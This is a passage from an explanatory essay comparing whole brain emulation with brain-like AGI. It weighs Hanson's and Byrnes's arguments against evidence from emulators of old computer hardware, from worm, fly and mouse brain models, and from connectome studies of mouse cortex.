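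Hanson and Byrnes could therefore both be right. Copying a brain without understanding it may be possible given enough time, but may still take longer than understanding it. Hanson's thousand-year limit is compatible with almost any order of events. His argument supports emulation coming first only if component-level understanding arrives well before algorithm-level understanding, which the argument doesn't show.

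Byrnes tries to compare copying a brain with understanding it by the number of separate things researchers must characterise for each. Copying requires them to characterise N things, such as types of neuron, and understanding requires M, such as working circuits. People who favour copying may assume that N is much smaller than M, as it is in computers, where a few kinds of transistor make up an enormous variety of circuits.

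Byrnes suspects that in brains N and M are about equal, because the low-level parts are so varied. One of his examples is the synaptic triad in the thalamus, where three neurons meet instead of the usual two, and one of them sends signals out through a dendrite. He expects there are many other parts just as odd. He also thinks that M can't be more than hundreds or low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and these have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain's algorithms.

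The estimate is rough, since it rests on one strange synapse and a hunch that there are more. The genetic limit also applies to N, because genes have to specify the types of neuron too. The two kinds of item may not be equally difficult, either. A laboratory could characterise many cell types in parallel with standard equipment, whereas working out what a circuit is for may take a new idea. But a short description of a circuit might be enough, while a model of a cell has to work in every situation the cell will meet.

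Comparing N with M isn't quite the right way to judge which would arrive first, because M counts everything that someone would have to understand for an emulation. The builders of brain-like AGI could skip a large part of that, including most of the hypothalamus circuits that Byrnes uses in several of his examples. So even if copying a brain is quicker than understanding all of it, understanding only the part that learns could be quicker still.

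### Could behaviour be the check?

Perhaps researchers could copy a brain without knowing what each part is for. They could run the whole emulation, check whether it acts like a person, and keep correcting it until it does.

Hobbyists have done something like this with the 6502, a 1970s processor. They removed the chip's packaging, photographed the circuit, traced its roughly 3,500 transistors and simulated them. They first got the simulation working inside a simulated Atari games console. According to NESdev's *6502*, a wiki page about the project, the accuracy of the video picture was a useful clue that the copy was correct. People could judge the picture without understanding the chip's design.

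This is about as close to Hanson's plan as anyone has come with a machine. But the team had big advantages over someone copying a brain. Engineers know exactly what a transistor does, a photograph of the circuit shows everything that matters, and the chip doesn't rewire itself as it runs.

Even with these advantages, good behaviour doesn't prove that a copy is right. The programmer known as Near, who wrote the Super Nintendo emulator bsnes, explained on near.sh that testers had tried every commercially released game and that every bug they found had been fixed. Near still refused to call the emulator perfect, because testing might have missed some event in some game. A human life contains far more situations than a game does.

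When an emulated brain behaves wrongly, it is hard to tell from its behaviour which part of the model is at fault. Suppose that thirty details of the model are in doubt and that each has two plausible versions. Testing each detail separately would take at most sixty tests, but a team that can only run the whole brain and judge whether the result seems normal has 2³⁰ combinations to choose from, or about a billion. This example exaggerates the problem, because a model that is nearly right often behaves nearly right, and software can use the remaining error to adjust the model's parameters step by step.

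Some people hope to fill the gaps in brain data with this kind of adjustment. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that training would find something that works, but not necessarily what the brain uses. It describes a hypothetical emulation that is just like a human for thirty seconds and then slowly becomes more alien, because its learning rules are trained substitutes for the real ones. Adjusting a model until it passes a test also makes passing that test weaker evidence. The team would need fresh tests, preferably ones long enough for learning to show.

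It isn't obvious what to test when comparing a brain with its copy. One commenter on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* asked what should count as the brain's "output". Speech and movement are the natural candidates, but a copy could match the original in both and still work differently inside. The commenter worried that such a copy might not be conscious.

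Testing an emulation's behaviour would still reveal gross failures. But like the black-box tests of a copied hippocampus, such testing is a much weaker check on an emulation that learns than on a frozen one.

### Simulating Pong one component at a time

Another commenter on Byrnes's post had the opposite worry. If a supercomputer simulated every molecule in someone's brain, the commenter argued, there would be very little doubt that the copy was accurate, whereas simplified models, based on somebody's idea of what matters, might miss something subtle. This seems right as far as it goes. A more detailed copy requires fewer decisions about what to leave out, but it also needs more computing power.

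Copying a system without understanding it can take far more computing power than running its algorithm directly, as Byrnes illustrates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A laptop can multiply two numbers itself, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator's chip multiplying them. The simulation gives the same answer but takes orders of magnitude longer. By analogy, Byrnes guesses that a computer could run the brain's learning algorithms with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power needed to simulate neurons running them. He admits that he offers no justification for the figure.

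In 2025 he added the example of DICE, a program that reproduces very early video games by simulating their electronic components. It is mentioned in a 2011 Ars Technica article about an emulator for the Super Nintendo games console. He took the article to show that even the fastest computer of 2011 couldn't run Pong, a game from 1972, at full speed in this way. *The world of perfect video game emulation* (2011), an online discussion of the article, quotes it as saying that DICE needed a 3 gigahertz processor to reach about five to ten frames a second.

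That is no longer true. According to the Emulation General Wiki, a 2014 version of DICE runs at full speed on a mid-range gaming PC. The documentation for a current version, Libretro's *DICE*, lists Pong among its games, gives a typical speed of around 60 frames a second and describes the hardware requirements as "Minimal". The wiki also explains that DICE simulates logic components, because these old machines had no central processor. The 2011 article was wrong to say that it simulates individual transistors. The 6502 simulation did model individual transistors, and an early version that ran in a web browser was about a million times slower than the original chip.

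So Byrnes's general point holds, but it is about how much computing power a copy needs. A copy that uses a hundred or even a million times more computation than necessary is still a copy, and Pong shows that a simulation can go from impractical to easy within a few years. The same inefficiency would matter far more for a brain, which is much larger than a games machine, and it would matter most if emulation were competing with AI that avoided it.

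Game emulators also suggest what people do when they lack the computing power for full detail. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, and an almost perfect emulator of it could barely run at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, much cruder emulators ran well on 25 megahertz PCs. Programmers had left out a lot of detail and then written patches for particular games that went wrong. They could do this because they knew how each game was supposed to look. A team that simplified its simulated neurons to save computing power would need similar knowledge of how the brain is supposed to behave.

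## What have attempts to emulate worms, flies and mice shown?

If people can copy a brain without understanding it, they should be able to do it first in a small animal whose wiring they have already mapped. Neuroscientists have complete connectomes of the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and maps of small pieces of the mouse brain. Models of these animals are the closest thing to a test of Hanson's view.

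*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, says that a model must meet a minimum standard to count as an emulation. The model must include nearly all of the animal's neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses, have a variety of cell types, treat each neuron as at least a single unit with its own voltage, and run on the timescale of spikes. The standard doesn't require learning, so a model that never learns could qualify. An inaccurate model could also qualify, because the standard covers only what goes into the model.

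### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through printed micrographs. Their map, pieced together from five worms, has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Researchers have since made about ten more worm connectomes.

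A wiring map like this shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another, and it doesn't always show whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. It also leaves out chemical signals that travel outside synapses, as oxytocin does in Leng's model. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release as signals, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs.

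These omissions matter in practice. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head while they watched the other neurons respond. Across the 23,433 pairs of neurons they measured, signals often didn't flow as the wiring predicted, because of signalling outside the synapses.

Several projects have tried to emulate the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers planned comprehensive models in the late 1990s but never built them. In 2005, the Virtual C. elegans project simulated the worm's control of movement, using machine learning to estimate parameters that nobody had measured. Nemaload, a project to study the worm's neurons using light, ran from 2011 to 2013 without producing an emulation.

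The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an international collaboration that started in 2011. In their 2014 paper *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues described the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The collaborators had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they borrowed values from other species. As of 2018, signals in their simulation went from the neurons to the body but not back. The virtual worm could crawl, but it couldn't follow a smell or learn.

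According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, attempts to emulate the worm have failed because of missing data, even though it has only 302 neurons and a complete wiring map. Recording from many neurons in a moving worm was barely possible when these projects began, and it's still difficult. One of the largest datasets covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 worms, for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two frames a second. If the report is right, nobody has yet properly tested copying in the worm, so the failures don't prove that emulation is hopeless, as some people conclude. But they are strong evidence against the idea that a wiring map is enough by itself.

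The most successful worm model so far, BAAIWorm, also needed more than the map. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*. They modelled 136 neurons that earlier studies had linked to sensing and movement, giving them realistic shapes and 14 types of ion channel. They checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells, and chose parameters for the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then connected the neurons according to the map.

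At that point the model had the right structure, but its network activity wasn't realistic, so Zhao and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections until the neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings of real worms. They put the model in a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the virtual worm zigzagged towards an attractive chemical. When they removed the synapses or gap junctions, the worm could no longer move forward properly.

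In BAAIWorm, the map of the worm's connections determined which neurons could affect each other, and fitting to recordings determined what those connections did. The model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, well below the minimum standard, and leaves out neuropeptides. Because its connections stay fixed after fitting, it can't learn to approach smells associated with food, as a real worm does.

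### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Fly researchers have had much more success with wiring alone. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain, from a female, has nearly 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types. *Nature* had published another map of a fly's whole nervous system in June, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

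Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female map into a running model of 127,400 neurons. They used one of the simplest kinds of artificial neuron that still fires spikes. The voltage v of each neuron changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T,

where V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the input that the neuron has recently received. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest. When another neuron fires, g jumps by

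w = ±0.275 mV × (number of synapses between them)

and then fades within several milliseconds. The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them, which software had predicted from the brain images. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets.

Shiu and colleagues took almost all of these numbers from earlier work. They fitted only one, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, which is the same for the whole brain. They set it using a well-known reflex in which a hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. They chose a value at which strongly stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

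The model then correctly predicted many results that Shiu and colleagues hadn't fitted it to. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make the fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could activate MN9. The wiring was clearly responsible, because when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations.

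Shiu and colleagues also tested the model's predictions for 106 cell types by using light to switch on the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but four did. That is 95 per cent accuracy, though always predicting "no" would have scored 87 per cent. Overall, they report that 91 per cent of 164 testable predictions matched experiments. Without this screen, the figure is 84 per cent.

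Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that taste neurons with the Ir94e receptor inhibit feeding, although they were thought to attract flies to low levels of salt. When Shiu and colleagues activated these neurons in real flies, the flies responded less to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, as the model had predicted. They also tested the model on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae when something disturbs them. The model identified the main neurons that earlier experiments had found in this circuit, and correctly predicted that one group of sensory neurons would hardly activate a cell that it connects to directly.

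Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to inhibit unless other neurons are already active. The model therefore failed to identify Phantom, a cell type that triggers feeding in real flies, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also did not show the importance of another cell type, Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they disabled a gene in the Usnea cells that flies need to make neuropeptides, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing the cells.

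The Usnea result resembles the problem that Byrnes described, in which a chemical outside the model has a large effect on behaviour. But a comparison with known behaviour and one well-chosen experiment were enough to find a likely cause. That is encouraging for whole brain emulation, though a short reflex with a visible result must be close to the easiest case.

### Training a model to see motion

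If researchers measure the connections between neurons but not the properties of individual cells, their model will have many unknown parameters. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to estimate these parameters in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which reduced the number of unknown parameters to 734, mostly the strengths of synapses between particular types.

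The researchers set these numbers by training the network on clips from an animated film, rather than by fitting them to recordings of neurons. The task was to estimate how things in the scene were moving, with the help of a small decoding network. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies. Experimenters already knew whether 32 types of neuron respond more to light or dark, and the models, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. They also correctly predicted which neurons respond to movement in particular directions.

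Predicting preferences for the direction of motion well required both the map and the training. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted light and dark preferences well, but they predicted direction preferences poorly. Models trained on the same task also did poorly if they had only the connections between cell types, without those between individual neurons.

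Even with the full map and the training, the 50 models differed in how their cells responded. In real flies, a type of cell called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the models, but in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. In this case the correct models had the lowest average error on the motion task, at 5.297, but the models that preferred downward motion were less than half a per cent worse, at 5.316, and those with no preference averaged 5.357. A team copying an unstudied part of the brain might therefore need to record from it to tell which version was right.

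Lappalainen and colleagues needed to know what the circuit was for, but not how it worked. That is more than the component-level understanding Hanson would require, but less than algorithm-level understanding. Training found a method, which they could then identify by inspecting the model. The method mostly agreed with what experimenters had found in real flies over many years.

### How much of the virtual fly comes from the fly?

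In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself when dusty, and then eats. *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, published by Human Progress, attributes the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The Decoder's article *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* also covered the demonstration.

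Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes how the company combined components that other researchers had already published. The brain is a model by Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu is a member of Eon's team. Lappalainen and colleagues' model supplies vision, but its signals are "somewhat 'decorative'" because they have little effect on what the fly does. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints.

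Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals between brain and body. When a leg touches sugar, the software activates the taste neurons, and when there is virtual dust, it activates the touch neurons of the antennae. It then reads the activity of a handful of neurons whose roles were already known from experiments. Two of them steer, another sets walking speed, others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon chose by hand how strongly each of the few neurons it uses should affect movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, produce the leg movements.

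The connectome therefore influences when the fly grooms, turns or eats, but engineers and trained controllers mostly determine how it moves. The model also largely or entirely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Eon Systems warns that the results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour.

A deliberately absurd experiment showed how little one can conclude from realistic movement. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They randomly assigned 148 signals from the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues point out that a randomly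 connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring, because all of the learning took place in the translating network.

Eon's fly still has some value. Its controllers respond to particular neurons that have the same role in real flies, whereas the sphinx's translator could learn to use almost any activity. Shuffling the connections in Shiu and colleagues' original model did destroy the feeding reflex, and Eon could run the same test with the body attached. If the fly still foraged, groomed and ate with its connections shuffled, the connectome would be contributing very little.

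A better fly emulation would replace the trained controllers with a simulated nerve cord, the part of the nervous system that controls the legs and wings. The new maps include the nerve cord, and Eon lists adding it as a next step. Brunton and colleagues think a realistic virtual animal is achievable, but that researchers must first identify thousands of sensory and motor neurons in the maps and connect them to the right sensors and muscles.

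### The mouse: recordings in place of a map

Nobody appears to have mapped a whole mouse brain yet. It has about 70 million neurons, whereas the male fly map that Januszewski and Jain announced as a record in September 2026 has 166,000. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and the connections of most of them still need proofreading. Projects under way aim to map pieces ten times larger.

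Without a complete map, modellers have had to infer the wiring or ignore it. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million rat cortical neurons. It placed realistic cells in a virtual volume, connected those whose branches came close together, and removed connections until the density looked right. The model's activity resembled a real cortex's in several ways. But the wiring was only statistically plausible, and many different combinations of connections and cell properties can produce similar activity.

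A model of mouse visual cortex shows the same difficulty. Billeh and colleagues (2020) simulated about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by simpler ones, and adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings from live mice. Independent experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. In 2023, however, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the pattern of electrical currents across the model's layers was wrong, even though its neurons fired at realistic rates. To improve the pattern, they had to change connection strengths and add feedback connections.

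Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network without a wiring map, using 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, along with where the mice were looking and how fast they were running. Part of the network is shared between mice, and another part converts its output into the activity of each recorded neuron. After training the network on several mice, they could adapt it to a new mouse by retraining only the parts around the shared core. It predicted how neurons would respond to images the mouse hadn't seen before.

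By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, this is a simulation of a piece of cortex. It is also a small example of a learned emulation, and it covers only what visual cortex does while a mouse watches a screen. None of these mouse or rat models produces an animal's behaviour.

Neurons are also harder to record in mice than in smaller animals, because light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes can follow individual neurons only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, there is no foreseeable way to record from all of a mouse's neurons at once. An emulation would therefore depend on inferring what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

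### Is it only a matter of data?

The three-page summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. Recordings have come closest in young zebrafish, covering about 80 per cent of the brain, and in the worm, covering about half of its neurons. Most recordings are too slow to show individual spikes and last only minutes or hours.

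According to the summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, "could arrive within the decade" for a price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The forecast seems reasonable for a model that meets the minimum standard, since Shiu and colleagues' fly model already comes fairly close. It falls short mainly because it treats all neurons as identical apart from their connections and the chemicals they release. But the summary is partly an appeal to funders, and Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Shiu, one of the report's five authors, owns shares in Eon.

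One of the best tests of emulation may come from the zebrafish. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single young fish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged the same fish's brain to map its wiring. According to the 2025 report, the map was expected within about a year. Researchers could build a model from the map and part of the recording, then check it against the rest.

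If data is the main obstacle, that would seem to favour Hanson's view, because people can collect data without understanding a brain. But they have to know which data to collect. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says it is not yet known which biological details an emulation needs, and proposes to find out by measuring nearly everything in small animals and seeing what the models can do without. That might work in a fly, but it is harder in a mouse, where nobody can measure everything.

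### What the builders already knew

The fly models are the best evidence so far that copying a circuit's wiring can produce a useful model before its makers understand the circuit. Shiu and colleagues simulated the wiring without programming in a method for deciding when to eat, and the results corrected a mistake experts had made about Ir94e neurons.

Still, they knew a lot about the circuit from the start. Earlier experiments had shown which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, and they used the known reflex to set the strength of the synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues knew that their circuit detects motion. Eon chose neurons whose effects on behaviour other laboratories had already established. In each case, this prior knowledge covered the circuit's inputs, outputs or function, but not the steps in between.

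It is easiest to learn what a neuron does when it is close to the senses or muscles. MN9 moves a visible part of the fly, so the model's predictions about it can be checked by watching the fly. Deep in the human cortex, a neuron may be many steps from any sense organ or muscle, and nobody knows what task to train its circuit on. The successes with flies don't show that copying would work in the cortex, although a complete model with accurate enough neurons might need labels only for those connected directly to the senses and muscles. The model neurons used by Shiu and colleagues were accurate enough for a reflex of a few steps.

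None of the worm or fly models learns from experience, so none of them tests the first premise for learning, which is the case that matters. A fly model could test this, because male flies remember being rejected by females and court differently afterwards. If a simulated male did the same and its builders couldn't explain how, Hanson would have his first real example of an emulation that works without being understood.

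## Does a map of the brain's wiring reveal how the brain learns?

The argument from five premises that brain-like AGI will come first needs only the weaker claim that nobody can turn a map of the brain's wiring into a working emulation without understanding the brain. It doesn't need the map to be enough to reveal the brain's learning algorithm, though people sometimes present the case that way. Whether the map is enough still matters for which technology arrives first. If a human connectome revealed how the brain learns, whoever had the map for an emulation would soon have most of what they needed for brain-like AGI too. Otherwise, the algorithm could remain unknown for years after the map was finished.

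Steven Byrnes accepts the first premise, but expects better maps of the cortex to be only slightly helpful for understanding how it learns.

### A snapshot of a trained network

Byrnes compares the cortex to an artificial neural network. The network starts with parameters, often random numbers, that set the strengths of its connections. Training then changes them a little at a time. If θ(t) stands for the parameters at step t and x(t) for what the network experiences at that step, training repeats

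θ(t+1) = θ(t) + L(θ(t), x(t)),

where L is the learning algorithm. Someone who opens the finished network finds only the last θ. In the same way, a connectome of an adult's cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. It gives only indirect evidence about L, because different algorithms can arrive at similar parameters.

The comparison is imperfect because a wiring map also shows the brain's architecture, meaning which layers and regions connect to which, and through what kinds of cell. In machine learning, engineers usually choose the architecture before training, and a good choice can make a network learn much better. Byrnes answers that neuroscientists already know a lot about the cortex's architecture, from what he guesses are hundreds of thousands of papers. He also thinks the whole cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. If so, a small sample contains all the important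 parts, and a whole-brain map is very unlikely to show anything about them that smaller studies haven't already measured. But if the cortex's regions learn in importantly different ways, small samples could miss the differences.

In 2026 Byrnes added that what matters for AGI is how a brain figures out something new, not what it already knows. Large language models are very good at applying existing knowledge. He thinks people might in principle decode what an animal knows from a snapshot of its cortex, and theorists have started working on this sort of problem. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* (2021), for example, is about recovering memories from the connections that store them, using only rough estimates of synaptic strength. But knowing an animal's memories wouldn't explain how it formed them.

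### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking neuroscientists for things such as "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) has now produced a first draft. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) report showing film clips and moving patterns to a mouse on a treadmill while recording about 76,000 neurons in its visual cortex, over 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each. They then removed the tissue and cut it into nearly 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days under constant supervision, and imaging the slices with five electron microscopes took about six months. Software found 524 million synapses and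 more than 200,000 cells, including cells that aren't neurons.

By September 2024, people and software had made more than a million corrections to the map. But only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output), and many of those axons were still incomplete. An axon can need 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week.

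In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the map to test whether neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect. For each of 148 neurons with proofread axons, they compared the cells it connected to with cells whose dendrites came within five thousandths of a millimetre of its axon but formed no synapse with it. To measure how similarly two neurons respond, they showed 250 new film clips to a "digital twin" of the mouse's visual cortex, built using the network that Wang and colleagues had introduced in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*.

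Partners responded more similarly than near misses. Synapses between similar neurons also tended to be larger, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later confirmed the wiring pattern with other measures of similarity, though in the same mouse.

As Ding and colleagues point out, this is the pattern we would expect from Hebbian learning, in which connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. But they also trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images, using gradient descent, a standard machine learning method that adjusts each connection in whichever direction reduces the network's errors. Gradient descent has no rule for connecting units that are active together, yet the trained network developed the same pattern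 about as strongly as the mouse. Removing the connections between similar units also hurt the network's performance more than removing random connections of the same strength.

So two quite different learning algorithms L can produce the same pattern in θ, apparently because the pattern is useful for seeing. This is good evidence for Byrnes's view because it comes from the best existing map of cortex.

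Much of the detail in a map of the cortex also seems to be specific to the animal it came from. In a fly, a cell type often consists of just a few neurons that do the same job in every fly, so researchers can use one fly's connectome to study another fly. In the mouse cortex, a single type includes a huge number of neurons that respond most strongly to different things. Bae and colleagues conclude that researchers need to record the activity and map the wiring of the same neurons in the same brain. Some of the differences between animals could arise as the brain grows rather than through learning, and the map doesn't show which ones.

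### Switches, dials and noise

A snapshot can still rule out some learning algorithms. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022), Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues looked for constraints on how the cortex learns. They used an earlier MICrONS map, about 300 times smaller than the cubic-millimetre one, and measured 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons of one type. Each synapse sits on a spine, a small bump on the receiving neuron, and stronger synapses have larger spines.

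Most models of learning treat the strength of a synapse like a dial that can point to any value. Dorkenwald and colleagues found that a model with two states fitted their data better:

log V = m + e,

where V is the volume of the spine's head, m takes one of two values, for "small" or "large", and e is continuous variation around that value. A typical large spine had about four and a half times the volume of a typical small one.

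They then looked at 160 pairs of neurons, each pair joined by two synapses. Both synapses have the same sending cell and the same receiving cell, so they have been exposed to much the same history of activity. If that history determines their size, they should be similar in size. In the fitted model, the two were in the same state about 82 per cent of the time, and the match was no weaker when they were farther apart. The leftover variation, e, showed little or no correlation between them. Synapses that shared only one of their two cells didn't match.

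This suggests that the joint activity of two neurons flips some cortical synapses between two states, and that something else causes the rest of the variation. It is a real but limited discovery about learning from a wiring map. Dorkenwald and colleagues write that the states could come from "a Hebbian or other synaptic plasticity rule". They tentatively favour the view that the synapses are switches, but learning might instead push them towards an upper or lower limit. The two states also no longer showed up when the researchers included synapses from axons whose cells they couldn't identify.

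They suspect that much of e comes from spontaneous fluctuations, because spines keep changing size even when drugs block the neurons' activity. *A dynamic connectome supports the emergence of stable computational function* (2017) describes a model that learns from rewards while its synapses also fluctuate at random. The model learned best when these fluctuations were about as large as those measured in real tissue. The paper concludes that the brain may learn by stochastic search, which means trying out random changes and favouring the ones that bring reward. So measurements of synapses, together with a theory, did lead to a hypothesis about the algorithm. But the fluctuations might just be noise that hides a switch, and a single snapshot can't show which is true, because it doesn't record when a synapse changed or whether a reward followed.

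A map can also be used to test a learning rule that researchers found some other way. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* (Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule from earlier work on pairs of neurons. When both neurons are active, calcium enters the synapse. A moderate amount weakens the synapse, and a larger amount strengthens it. Ecker and colleagues added this rule to the Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex and simulated ten minutes of activity in about 212,000 neurons. Fewer than 18 per cent of the connections changed. The changes depended on which neurons fired together, whether synapses were clustered on a dendrite, and where a connection was in the network. They then confirmed the predictions they could test in the MICrONS map. This supports the rule, but other rules might pass the same test.

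That is a serious worry, because quite different learning rules can do the same job. In *Evolving to learn*, Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) used a computer to evolve learning rules for networks of spiking neurons and found several that were functionally equivalent. Real synapses make the problem worse, because several rules can operate at one synapse and various rules may combine to produce one kind of learning, according to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024). An editorial, *The diversity of the plasticitome*, argues that the rules differ so much between types of synapse that neuroscientists should map them in their own atlas, as they map wiring in a connectome.

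Not knowing which learning rules the brain uses would be a bigger problem for emulation than for brain-like AGI. People building AGI can use any rule that learns well, but a faithful emulation needs the rules that the person's brain uses.

### Circuits that don't have to be learned

Byrnes expects maps to be far more useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem than for the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum, which he says run large-scale learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem have special-purpose circuits, each of which does one job in its own way. If genes rather than experience determine most of a circuit's wiring, a map of that wiring shows much of its program.

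In 2026 Byrnes described this part of the brain as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, and estimated that researchers carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate the job would take centuries. Most groups get little attention unless they are relevant to a well-studied disease, as the hunger circuits are to obesity. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study first, but they would still have to do the experiments because, as Byrnes admits, a map alone won't show which cells are responsible for compassion.

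The fly models offer some support for this view. Shiu and colleagues' model did best at feeding and grooming, which are largely innate, and predicted them mostly from wiring. But one of Byrnes's own examples counts against it, because the oxytocin neurons whose coordination doesn't show up in a map of synapses are in the hypothalamus. Byrnes does say that maps would be more useful if they also recorded chemical signals and their receptors.

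If he is right about where maps help most, connectomics helps emulation more than brain-like AGI, because builders of brain-like AGI could do without most of the innate circuits. He wants more funding for connectomics because he hopes these circuits will show how to give an AI good motives.

### Could a human map be different?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expresses more doubt that maps are harmless. In a 2026 exchange with Byrnes under the essay, its author accepted that if the MICrONS data are already good, that gives some support to Byrnes's position, but said that human cortex might differ enough from mouse cortex to give AI researchers new ideas. A map of human cortex might also let them build crude emulations that work badly at first and become capable after training, which wouldn't require anyone to find the brain's learning algorithm in the map.

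Byrnes replied that most of the information the author was worried about got out long ago. Researchers have already published a map of a piece of human cortex with around 16,000 neurons and 130 million synapses. If human cortex has some special wiring, it may well turn up in a sample like this before anyone maps a whole human brain. But this sample could miss it, because the piece is only 0.15 millimetres thick, which Bae and colleagues note makes its local circuits less complete. The map's first release also included only 104 proofread cells.

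The author was also concerned that people could reuse the tools and data. The author thought that publishing even a mouse connectome would probably make it significantly easier to build a partial emulation. Companies looking for the brain's "core algorithm" would also want better scanners. Cheap scanning could also weaken the snapshot argument. Nobody can scan the same brain twice, but a laboratory could map a hundred mice at different stages of learning a task and compare them. The comparison would show roughly how the wiring changes during learning, which might narrow down L considerably.

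For now, Byrnes has the stronger case about mouse cortex, because people have studied a large map of it and still can't tell from the wiring whether it learns by Hebbian learning or gradient descent. About human cortex, he and the author are both guessing. They also disagree less than it sounds. The author had no firm view on connectomics and expected to defer to Byrnes on much of it, and Byrnes agreed with the essay's main point about projects that try to build complete human emulations.

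### What an early map would leave out

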